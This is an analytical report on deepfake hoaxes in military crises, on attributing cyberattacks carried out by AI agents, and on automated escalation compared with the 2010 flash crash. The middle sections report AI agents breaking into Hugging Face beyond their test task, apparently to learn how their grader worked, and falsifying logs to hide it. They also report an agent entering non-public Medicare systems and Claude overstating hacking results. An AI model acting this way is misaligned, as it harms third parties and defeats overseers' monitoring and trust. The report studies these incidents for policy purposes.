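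According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Pakistan put its air force on the highest alert, and fighters flew patrols with live ammunition. The prime minister hurried back to the capital. One security official spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops to the Indian border. In a Reuters story carried by RFE/RL, a diplomat with knowledge of the calls confirmed Dawn's report.

Pakistani officials contacted Washington, and Condoleezza Rice, then the US Secretary of State, phoned the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night. He denied making any such call. The alarm had faded within about 24 hours.

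In *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), Mukherjee said he had learned of the hoax call to Zardari only from "friends from third countries". He had spoken to Zardari just once before, six months earlier. This helps explain why a human impostor could fool Zardari, who hardly knew Mukherjee's voice. A caller with a voice generator might also deceive leaders who talk every week.

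Nobody has publicly proved who made the call. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) reported that Pakistan's information minister insisted it came from "a verified official phone number" of the Indian foreign ministry. Indian officials suggested the caller had falsified the number. A year later, Dawn named Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant held in a Karachi prison, as the caller. He had apparently used a mobile phone in his cell.

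### Why most alarms are false

Software that detects fakes can flag far more real videos than fake ones when fakes are rare. Suppose an intelligence service screens 100,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the real videos. It will flag 95 fakes and 4,995 real videos, so only about 2% of the flagged videos will be fake.

In general form:

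share of flagged items that are fake = r × s ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of all items that are fake, s the share of fakes the detector catches, and f the share of real items it wrongly flags. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the same problem, with a few enemy missiles among thousands of friendly flights.

| Share of all items that are fake | Flagged items that are fake | Unflagged items that are fake |
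|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 5% |

The detector is the same in every row. Fact-checkers mostly test videos that already look suspicious, so they work near the bottom of the table, where an alarm is likely to be correct. A service that screens every video is at the top. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about 1 in 1,000 real videos, instead of 1 in 20.

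Detectors' confidence scores are easy to misread. In March 2026, one tool rated a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as "96.9 percent AI-generated", while other tools reached the opposite conclusion, according to *What's real anymore?*, an AFP article in the Oman Observer. A different program gave a fake picture of burning oil fields in Qatar a score of only 73%.

Results also depend on which part of a file the software examines. When Alt News tested the video of General Chaudhry, its tool rated the sound 99% likely to be AI-generated and the pictures 3%. A detector that checked only the pictures would have missed the forgery. NewsMeter's *Fact Check* ran seven programs on the sound alone, and five flagged it with high confidence. These single cases can't establish an error rate, but they show that a forged recording can get past two programs out of seven.

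Teaching people to recognise fakes can also make them doubt real media. In an experiment cited by Twomey and colleagues, it made participants better at spotting deepfakes but reduced their ability to identify real media by 9%. If that means nine percentage points, participants shown 1,000 items with a single fake among them would wrongly doubt about 90 more real items and catch at most one more fake.

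### The liar's dividend

Once the public knows that anyone can fake a video, a person caught on a real one can call it fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". It grows as people hear more about deepfakes, so warnings about them may increase it.

Twomey and colleagues analysed 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. Much of the misinformation came from people who described real media as deepfakes. Some believed that world leaders were dead and that deepfakes had replaced them.

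The study covered only tweets containing the word "deepfake". Someone who believed a fake would have had no reason to use the word, so the sample largely leaves out people who were fooled. It also excludes tweets in Russian and Ukrainian. The study is good evidence that false accusations of fakery were common in this debate, but it can't show whether they did more harm than the fakes.

Netanyahu met the same suspicion four years later, in March 2026, when a rumour spread that an Iranian strike had killed or wounded him and that Israel was hiding it with an AI double. The supposed proof was a press conference in which he seemed to have six fingers. The video was real, but *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that one post about the fingers had nearly five million views. His staff released more footage to prove that he was alive. Users called each new video a deepfake, and so did Grok,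 the chatbot built into X, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

Propaganda can damage a government's own case. The researcher Alimardani told PolitiFact that the Iranian authorities had illustrated real deaths with fabricated pictures. People who denied that the bombing had happened then cited the exposed fakes to support their claim.

In a war, this doubt may be more dangerous than belief in a fake. If Zelensky had really announced a ceasefire in March 2022, some soldiers might have kept firing, because his government had just warned them to expect a fake video of him telling them to stop fighting. Ukraine's warning probably still did more good than harm because, unlike general advice to distrust video, it described one particular message and left viewers free to believe his other speeches.

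### Could a fake start a war?

For a fake to set off fighting between two sides, it must first reach someone who can order the use of force, or the people who brief her. They must believe it and think it calls for military action, not just a protest or a question. Forces must then act before anyone corrects the mistake, and the other side must respond with force.

| Fake | Time before correction or removal | Who believed it | What stopped it | Furthest point reached |
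|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky's surrender, 2022 | Less than a day on the main Western platforms | Few, as far as anyone knows | Early warning, Zelensky's reply, removal | The public |
| Pakistani general's admission, 2025 | At least six days on X | Several newsrooms | Fact-checkers, but only in part | National news |
| Messages from "Rubio", 2025 | Up to three weeks | Unknown | A State Department warning | Three foreign ministers |
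| Radar picture from the Tehran Times, 2026 | Long enough for 950,000 views | Unknown | Fact-checkers, but only in part | The public |
| Call to Zardari, 2008 (no AI) | About 24 hours | Pakistan's president and his staff | Rice's call to the real minister | Armed air patrols |

No known deepfake has completed this chain, or even led to a military order. The 2008 call went furthest. Pakistan's president believed it, and the country's air force prepared to fight. But Pakistan's leaders waited for evidence of an Indian attack instead of attacking first, and India was not mobilising.

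Tech Policy Press' *The information crisis that brought India and Pakistan to the brink* argues that in May 2025 mainstream newsrooms amplified propaganda they should have filtered. That is well documented. The evidence that this brought the two countries to the brink is weaker, because it would require an Indian or Pakistani leader to have acted on a fake, and no such case is known. India's strikes were a response to a real terrorist attack.

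Fakes could still affect a crisis indirectly. A public that believes its navy has destroyed the enemy's main port may resent a ceasefire, and its government may hesitate to agree to one. This is plausible, and ISD gives a similar warning, but nobody has measured this effect.

The lack of cases is only moderately reassuring. The Zelensky video was crude and its target was alert, and the person who imitated Rubio seems to have wanted passwords or secrets. A government that moved forces because of a fake call might keep quiet about it. The public might never have heard about the 2008 call if journalists had not found out.

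### Watermarks, signatures and calling back

Another way to expose a fake is to find out where the file came from. Some AI companies hide a watermark in the pictures their tools make, a faint pattern that software can detect but people can't see. Google's version, SynthID, showed that a Google tool had generated all or part of the supposed radar picture from Qatar, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*. But a picture without the watermark may still be fake, because it may come from another company's tool or from a program that a state built for itself.

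A digital signature marks genuine material. A camera or a ministry uses a secret key to compute a code from the file. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. A signature confirms only who signed the file and that it is unaltered, not that a caption is true. False captions were common in May 2025, when people passed off a Gaza skyline as a burning Pakistani city.

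Stolen accounts and keys are another weakness. The hackers at Ukraine 24 published under the station's own name, as did whoever used the Karachi port's account. Most phones also don't sign their pictures, so an official could deny a massacre by pointing out that the witness's video has no signature.

The standard check on a telephone call is to hang up and ring back. Pakistan's procedure in 2008 required staff to take down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry, involve Pakistan's diplomats in Delhi, and then return the call. According to Dawn, senior presidential staff skipped all of these steps because of the tension over Mumbai. The same caller also tried to reach Rice, but American officials made their usual checks and never put him through.

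Calling back works even against a perfect imitation of a voice, because a return call to the ministry's switchboard reaches the real ministry even if the caller falsified the number on the recipient's screen. The recipient has to take the switchboard number from their own records, since an impostor could give them a number the impostor controls.

The person who answers a call to check may be wrong, though. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* draws on leaked American cables from that week. On 1 December, three days after the call, a senior official in the Indian foreign ministry told American diplomats that Mukherjee really had telephoned Zardari. She corrected this two days later. The American ambassador thought the official had seen notes prepared for a possible conversation and assumed that it had taken place. If Pakistan had rung the official's office on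 the first night, it might have been told that the hoax call was genuine.

Time pressure makes all this harder. The minister may be asleep or on an aircraft, and a caller who threatens an immediate attack gives the recipient a reason not to wait. Governments can agree on code words and deputies beforehand, and keep a line to a third country that both sides trust. Rice acted as the go-between in 2008, but it took her most of a night.

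### Where the fakes were believed

The interpreting step failed in the newsrooms that reported General Chaudhry's faked admission and in the Pakistani president's office in 2008, but it worked in Ukraine. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows whether it failed for the officials contacted by the Rubio impersonator.

Finding the original of the general's video required perhaps an hour, which newsrooms had if they were willing to let competitors publish first. Pakistan might have needed only minutes to call Delhi back, and it had at least a day, though its leaders could not have known that. During the Iran war, confirming damage with a new commercial satellite picture could take two weeks, far longer than most crises would allow.

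People caught nearly all of these fakes, sometimes with the help of software. Ordinary viewers and Zelensky exposed the surrender video, fact-checkers exposed the general's video and the radar picture, and Rice uncovered the hoax call.

There is strong evidence that AI produced the surrender video, the general's voice and the radar picture. The public evidence for the Rubio messages is a State Department cable. There is no public evidence that any of the AI fakes changed a military decision. In the one case that put armed aircraft in the air, the caller used an ordinary telephone.

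## Break-ins by AI agents and the problem of naming the attacker

Nobody has publicly proved who telephoned President Zardari in 2008. Investigators of computer break-ins routinely have the same difficulty identifying the attacker, because an intruder can work from another continent through other people's machines. AI agents make this even harder. In July 2026, a company took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked someone.

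### How investigators name an attacker

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide the work of identifying an attacker into three layers. At the technical layer, investigators establish how the intruder got in. At the operational layer, they work out what kind of operation it was and what sort of group could have run it. At the strategic layer, they decide who was responsible and why, which a government needs to know before it responds.

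Most investigations begin with "indicators of compromise", the traces that an intruder leaves on a network. These include the internet addresses of servers and hashes, which are short codes computed from files that let investigators recognise the same malicious program on another network. They also include the intruder's habits, such as emailing junior employees until one opens an attachment.

An attacker's working hours can suggest where they are based. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that activity on the intruders' servers dropped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Attackers also reuse code to save effort. The sabotage program Stuxnet and the spying program Duqu shared modules that few others could have had, so researchers were fairly sure the same people wrote both.

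A motive is harder to find in computer evidence. After intruders stole files from the Pentagon and NASA in the late 1990s, American investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications and human informants. They also checked old satellite pictures of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. This evidence let them attribute the thefts to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Private companies seldom have such sources, though one security firm used photographs in an online album to trace a hacker known as "cpyy" to a Chinese army building in Shanghai.

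Rid and Buchanan stress that uncertainty usually grows from one layer to the next. In an invented example, investigators are 95% sure how the intruder got in, 80% sure which group uses that method, and 60% sure that a government gave that group its orders. The whole chain then has a 46% chance of being right (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6). A minister who hears only about the first layer may think the attacker's identity is nearly certain.

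Politics also affects attribution. Governments investigate hardest when the damage is great, and may not investigate at all when they see none. Investigators may also blame whoever they expected to be responsible.

### False clues at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malicious software shut down the stadium's wireless network and the official website, so some visitors couldn't print their tickets. Researchers called the program Olympic Destroyer. Within days they found that some fragments of its code resembled the work of North Korean hackers and others resembled the work of Chinese hackers.

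Researchers at the security company Kaspersky concluded that the best evidence linking Olympic Destroyer to North Korea had been planted. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden header in each program that records which tools built it. The header in one part of Olympic Destroyer exactly matched the header in an older program by Lazarus, a group linked to the North Korean government. But the header listed older tools than the ones that had built that part of Olympic Destroyer, so somebody must have copied it from the Lazarus program to mislead investigators.

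In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with this and other attacks. Britain also blamed the GRU and said it had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Russia, whose team could not compete under its own flag because of a doping scandal, denied involvement.

A single false clue is easy to plant but hard to make consistent with all the other clues. Kaspersky exposed the forged header in about a month, but formal charges took 32 months. A government under pressure to retaliate in the first week would have had mostly the false clues to rely on. Nobody knows how often more careful forgeries have succeeded.

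### GTG-1002

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It reported that a group it labelled GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and judged with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state.

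According to the company, AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while humans stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. That share depends heavily on what one counts. If a break-in has 1,000 small steps and a person decides five of them, AI does 99.5% of the steps, but the five may include the choice of victim and the decision to steal the data. Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check them.

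China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without evidence and said that China opposed hacking. It had a point about the evidence, because Anthropic described the stages of the campaign but published no indicators of compromise and named neither a victim nor a Chinese agency. So other companies couldn't search their networks for the same intruders, and outsiders couldn't test the link to China.

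Several security researchers were sceptical for other reasons. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Others pointed out that hackers have automated their work for decades and that this campaign mostly failed. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

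The claim that the hackers used Claude is probably sound, because Anthropic had the records of its own service and had reason to be embarrassed by them, although it also stood to gain from a story that made its model look powerful. The claim about China may well be right, but the public has to take it on trust.

Rid and Buchanan concluded that states with strong intelligence agencies would be better at attribution than any company. The reverse was true in this case, because the attackers were a company's customers and it could see the operation from the inside. If the attackers had run a freely available model on their own computers, no company would have had that view.

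Agents also weaken several older clues to an attacker's identity. An agent can work at any hour, so its activity doesn't reveal a time zone. It can write new code for each victim, and emails without the mistakes of a non-native speaker. It also has no personal photos for investigators to trace.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. During the test, the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

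| Date | What happened | What people knew about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | The public knew of an attack, but not that OpenAI's agents were behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were likely responsible | The company that ran the agents knew |
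| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | The public could read a detailed account |

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, was one of the outside investigators. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had thought they were isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the program that scored their test answers worked. METR thought this explained the attack better than an attempt to steal the answers.

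The agents also tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Investigators normally take falsified logs as a sign of a guilty human. Rid and Buchanan add that an attacker who keeps hitting the same target after getting in may be a large organisation with confused lines of command. An investigator who had to name a culprit on 17 July could therefore have made a reasonable but mistaken case for a foreign intelligence service.

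### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's other known incident did less damage and took longer to come to light. In June 2026, during another internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The company reported no evidence that personal records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

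At least ten weeks therefore passed between the access and the report. The agent's operator should know first because it has the logs, but someone has to check them, and people rarely look for an intruder when nothing is missing. If a foreign ministry had asked OpenAI in July whether its models had accessed the portal, an employee might honestly have said no.

### Ordered, accidental or induced

Before AI agents, investigators who had identified the organisation behind a break-in had usually come close to establishing that the attack was intended, because people who hack for an army mostly do so on orders. When an AI agent breaks in, investigators may know who owns it and still not know whether anyone intended the attack.

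| Explanation | What the victim sees | Where the deciding evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The owner ordered it | A break-in by the owner's agent | The instructions that people gave the agent |
| It was an accident | The same | The task it received, and the steps it took from there |
| A third party induced it | The same | The text the agent read just before it changed course |

The evidence in the last column is mostly in the owner's hands.

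The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit neatly into any row, because OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. It is similar to an artillery exercise in which the crew shells a village by mistake. Most people would call that an accident, but the villagers may want to know why the exercise was held so close to them.

METR could say something about the agents' purpose because the agents had written so much down, whereas human hackers seldom leave an explanation of their reasons. These records have limits as evidence, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what determined its behaviour, and agents that falsify logs may produce other misleading records.

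There is no public case of a third party turning one state's agent against another state, but the method is plausible. The third party could plant instructions on a web page that the agent will read, as described earlier for chatbots. The forgers of Olympic Destroyer had to imitate another group's tools, and the imitation had a flaw, but an attacker who hijacked an agent would be using the owner's actual tool. The technical clues would all correctly point to the agent's owner, so the victim's investigators could get the first two layers right and still blame the wrong government.

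### When a weapon fires unexpectedly

The same question arises with autonomous weapons, but there is much less time to answer it. If a patrol drone shot at a foreign ship, wreckage and radar tracks might identify the drone's owner within hours. But only the owner's secret records could show why the drone fired, as with the air-defence battery described at the start.

Something close to this happened without AI on 9 March 2022, when India fired a supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It came down near the town of Mian Channu and killed nobody. Pakistan made the incident public the next day. On 11 March, India said a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental launch.

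Pakistan didn't retaliate, but it didn't simply accept the explanation and demanded a joint investigation, which India refused. India had first blamed the equipment, but in August its air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. India may have been honest both times, since it had five months to investigate before changing its account.

An accident was easier to believe because only one missile was fired, no warhead exploded, and India and Pakistan were not in a crisis that week. It would have been much harder to believe in May 2025, when the two countries were already bombing each other.

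### Who answers for an accident

Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a government is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders. The same rule would presumably cover a navy's drone. A government can plead an irresistible or unforeseen event, but not if its own conduct helped cause the situation or it had accepted the risk. A government that deploys a weapon that picks its own targets would have trouble denying either.

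A private company's acts count as the state's only in limited circumstances, for example if the government directed or controlled them, or later adopted them as its own. On the published facts, the United States did not attack Hugging Face or Medicare.

Even so, a government still has duties. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. If the same reasoning applies to AI agents, a government that learns of a runaway agent on its territory and gives no warning may be liable for the harm that follows. But as long as the company itself hadn't noticed, the government wouldn't know either.

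Intention still matters when a state decides whether to use force in self-defence, which it may do only against an armed attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), which concerned clashes between Iran and the United States, the same court asked whether Iran had aimed particular missiles and mines at American ships. A victim therefore needs some view of why a weapon fired before it shoots back, though it can claim compensation without knowing the reason.

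### The channel between Washington and Beijing

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington that week and agreed to set up a channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

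The governments didn't settle what would count as an incident. EconoTimes noted in November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

Experts who spoke to VOA suggested quite different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The recent cases come out differently under the two:

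| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | None reported on that scale |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | No, because the portal is Australian | No |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Unknown, because Anthropic named no victims | Unknown |

The first threshold could produce many alerts. The second could leave out an agent that is loose but hasn't broken anything yet, which is when a warning would help most. Neither would clearly cover the false report about a Chinese ship, in which a chatbot's error put aircraft in the air but no agent broke into anything.

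A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers an older model. Each promised to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. That threshold was narrow enough for both sides to recognise, and only governments owned the weapons it covered. Triolo pointed out that Washington and Beijing would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents to them. The Medicare case suggests the companies would also need to search for incidents, since even an alert on the day of discovery would have come about two months late.

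Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. An incident channel makes more sense for accidents, because a state that ordered an attack won't announce it, and a victim that uses the channel to complain will probably hear a denial. If China was behind GTG-1002, such a channel would not have changed much.

### What happened in November

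The next round of talks was due in November, around a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the 19th. Bessent announced the main result on American television the next day. The two presidents, he said, had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. (He used the Trump administration's term, "super intelligence".)

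China's official version was less specific. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

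Neither side's account of the meeting included a notification threshold. Four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the channel had been promised but was still mostly not in place. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

The agreement on human involvement could make an accident harder to explain. If a Chinese or American weapon fires by itself in a major operation, its government will have to say either that a human ordered the shot or that the government broke the agreement.

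### Would a rival believe "our AI did it"?

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out that deterrence works only if an attacker expects to be caught. They worry that AI will make attacks harder to trace. Even if an attack is traced, the attacker can still try to avoid blame by claiming it was an accident.

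How much the excuse is worth depends on how often guilty states use it:

chance of a real accident = a × t ÷ (a × t + (1 − a) × g)

Here a is the chance of an accident before anyone offers an explanation, t is the chance that a state which had an accident says so, and g is the chance that a state which ordered the attack falsely claims an accident. Suppose the victim initially thinks an accident is 20% likely, and t is 90%.

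| Guilty states that claim an accident | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 20% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 5% | 82% |

In the first row, the claim doesn't help distinguish guilty states from innocent ones, because both behave alike. If states can make the claim without consequence, the excuse undermines itself, because each false claim that succeeds makes the next honest one less credible, much as known deepfakes make people doubt genuine recordings.

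A claim is more credible if the state backs it with steps that a guilty state would want to avoid. A government could hand over the agent's logs, let foreign investigators question the engineers, pay compensation, or switch the system off. OpenAI went some way in this direction when it admitted responsibility and outsiders published their own findings. An intelligence agency would have far more to lose, because its logs could reveal what else its agents had broken into. An honest agency might keep quiet for that reason and look guilty.

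An admission is also more convincing if it comes before the victim has traced the attack. India admitted responsibility only after Pakistan had publicly shown the debris.

The choice of victims can also help show whether a break-in was an accident. OpenAI's agents struck an American company and an agency of an American ally, which would be odd targets for a secret American operation. Suppose instead that a state reports three accidents, all in the same rival's networks. If a stray agent has a one in five chance of ending up in those networks, the chance that all three would do so is one in 125. A state could defeat this test by staging a few harmless accidents elsewhere, but that takes planning and increases the risk of discovery.

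Evidence of human involvement can also expose a false claim that an AI agent ran out of control. If the operators of GTG-1002 had made that claim, Anthropic could have answered that people kept returning to approve the next stage. That answer would have relied on the 10 to 20% of the work that people still did. As agents need less supervision, deliberate attacks will look more like accidents, and attackers will be more tempted to use this excuse.

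Before 2026 a rival would probably have dismissed a state's claim that an attack was an accident. The attack on Hugging Face is a documented case in which such a claim was true, so the claim now deserves consideration, but dishonest governments can also cite the case as a precedent. The most sensible rule is probably to make states pay for the damage whatever the cause, and to consider intent only when deciding whether to retaliate. This would remove part of the reward for lying, but a state that must pay for every accident it admits would have less reason to use the incident channel.

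Generous and his colleagues add that nobody could deter a powerful AI system outside human control, because threats of punishment might not influence it. Threats may still work on the people who decide how carefully to test it. Working out who or what was behind an attack takes days or weeks of investigation, but a flash war between automated systems would leave only seconds.

### Who noticed, and how late

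At Hugging Face and in the Medicare portal, the deciding step failed, because agents acted outside their task and no human approved or stopped the act. In the GTG-1002 case, the attackers' loop worked as they intended, but the model misinterpreted their requests as legitimate work.

The Hugging Face attack lasted at most three days, and OpenAI took another seven days after it ended to connect it with its own agents. In the Medicare case, discovery took about two months. Nobody has published how long a proper search of the logs would have taken, but it could have prevented something only if it had happened during the tests.

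Anthropic detected GTG-1002. Hugging Face reported the July break-in, and OpenAI identified the agents responsible. OpenAI also found the Medicare access. No government is known to have identified any of these agents first.

The evidence that AI caused the Hugging Face attack is strong, since OpenAI accepted responsibility and outside investigators examined the agents' messages. The evidence in the Medicare case is good, though it comes mainly from OpenAI. There is also good evidence that AI did much of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign, but Anthropic is the only source for the exact share and for the link to the Chinese state.

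## Simulated crises with AI on both sides

Investigators would have far less time to find out who or what started a flash war than OpenAI had after the attack on Hugging Face. No flash war has ever happened. People who worry about one base their case mainly on a stock-market crash in 2010, and researchers have since run games in which AI plays the leaders of hostile states.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

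In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Paul Scharre warned that automated weapons could escalate a conflict, much as trading algorithms had made markets fall sharply within minutes.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were falling because of worries about European debt. The main indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they dropped another 5 to 6% in minutes, then recovered almost as fast. These figures come from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the SEC and CFTC, the US agencies that regulate shares and futures.

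According to an edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2.32 p.m. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand.

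High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding much at once, so at 2.41 they began to sell them. All this trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The price fell 3% in four minutes.

By 2.45 there were too few other buyers, and the high-frequency programs were largely trading with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price fell another 1.7%.

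In the final drop, the price fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in roughly 500 milliseconds, according to *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010). Duffy, who was testifying to a Senate subcommittee, was chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange where these futures trade. Some traders had placed stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one stop order pushed the price down far enough to trigger the next.

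At 2.45.28 the exchange's software calculated that further stop orders would push the price past a preset limit, and it paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter orders, but the exchange didn't carry them out. When trading resumed, the price steadied, then rose nearly 4% in three minutes. The pause stopped the fall, apparently by giving buyers time to return, even though the fund's program that had started the fall kept selling until about 2.51.

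Some shares kept falling. Many trading firms had built automatic pauses into their programs, and when the programs all paused at once, hardly anyone was left to buy. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting company Accenture, but Duffy believed that orders then moved to other exchanges without a rule to slow trading. Less than two minutes later, Accenture shares traded at one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades across the market.

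Duffy had an obvious interest in praising his own exchange's software, though the timing supports him.

Sources disagree about how much high-frequency traders were to blame for the crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* calls their algorithms the primary drivers. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied the exchange's trading records and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. A presentation by Kirilenko and colleagues adds that 16 such accounts made up 29% of the day's volume and followed much the same strategy as on the three days before. This makes the comparison with war more worrying, because programs that were working normally still made the fall worse, and Horowitz and Scharre expect the same of automated weapons.

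### What war shares with a market, and what it lacks

Rival armed forces, like rival traders, keep their programs secret and gain from reacting first. Their systems could also get caught in the same kind of feedback loop. The fund's program sold faster in response to trading that its own sales had helped cause. Similarly, a drone swarm that fires more when it detects more incoming fire would be reacting partly to shots it had provoked.

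But a falling share price attracts bargain hunters, which tends to limit the fall. War has no equally dependable limit, since casualties may make a government more willing to stop or more determined to take revenge. Traders also see the same published prices, whereas each army relies on its own sensors, which the enemy may be jamming or spoofing. Unlike a trade, a missile strike cannot be cancelled afterwards.

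The most important difference is that a stock exchange can pause all traders at once. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article proposes a treaty that would require a similar circuit breaker in every autonomous weapon and decision-support system. It would trigger when a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants and the kinds of weapons in use, passed a set limit. The article concedes that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying below the limit, and that defenders might lose ground during a pause.

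Pausing one army's weapons may do little good while the enemy keeps firing, just as pausing trading in Accenture's shares on one exchange did little good while trading continued elsewhere. A state could still limit its own systems without a treaty, which would at least stop them from adding to the escalation.

### How fast an exchange of fire grows

Suppose two automated forces fire at each other every two seconds, and each uses 5% more force than the other has just used. Neither has to be aggressive for this to happen. Both might be trying to match the enemy exactly, with sensors that overestimate incoming fire by 5%. If their commanders take five minutes to review the situation, there is time for 150 rounds:

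1.05¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1,500

Each side is now using about 1,500 times as much force as at the start. If each reply is instead 5% weaker than the last, force falls to 0.95¹⁵⁰, or about 0.0005, of its starting level, and the exchange has practically ended before the review is finished. One side's total fire would never exceed 20 times its first salvo, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20.

In general form:

force after the review = F × r^(T ÷ t)

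F is the force of the first salvo, r the size of each reply compared with the one before, T the length of the review, and t the time between replies.

| Each reply | Time between replies | Force after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% stronger | 2 seconds | 1,500 times the first salvo |
| 1% stronger | 2 seconds | 4 times |
| 5% stronger | 1 minute | 1.3 times |
| 5% weaker | 2 seconds | 0.0005 times |

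Whether the conflict grows depends on how much force each reply uses compared with the last, but fast replies leave people no time to intervene. If one reply came every hour and each used 5% more force than the last, the force would still reach 1,500 times its original level, but this would take more than six days, and the two governments could talk in the meantime.

The two sides may also behave differently. If one replies with 5% more force than it received and the other with 10% less, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945, so one side's restraint can make the fighting die out. If the more aggressive side adds 20% each time, the product is 1.20 × 0.90 = 1.08, and the fighting grows despite the other side's restraint.

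Real armies would run out of missiles long before the force grew 1,500-fold. A side that fired one missile in the first round and 5% more in each later round would have used about 100 after 72 seconds, and would need more than 30,000 to keep firing for the full five minutes. The exchange would stop when the launchers were empty, or continue with other weapons. An automatic pause after 30 seconds would have limited the force to about twice its starting level.

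The 2010 crash is evidence about speed. Most wargames with AI are evidence about the size of the replies.

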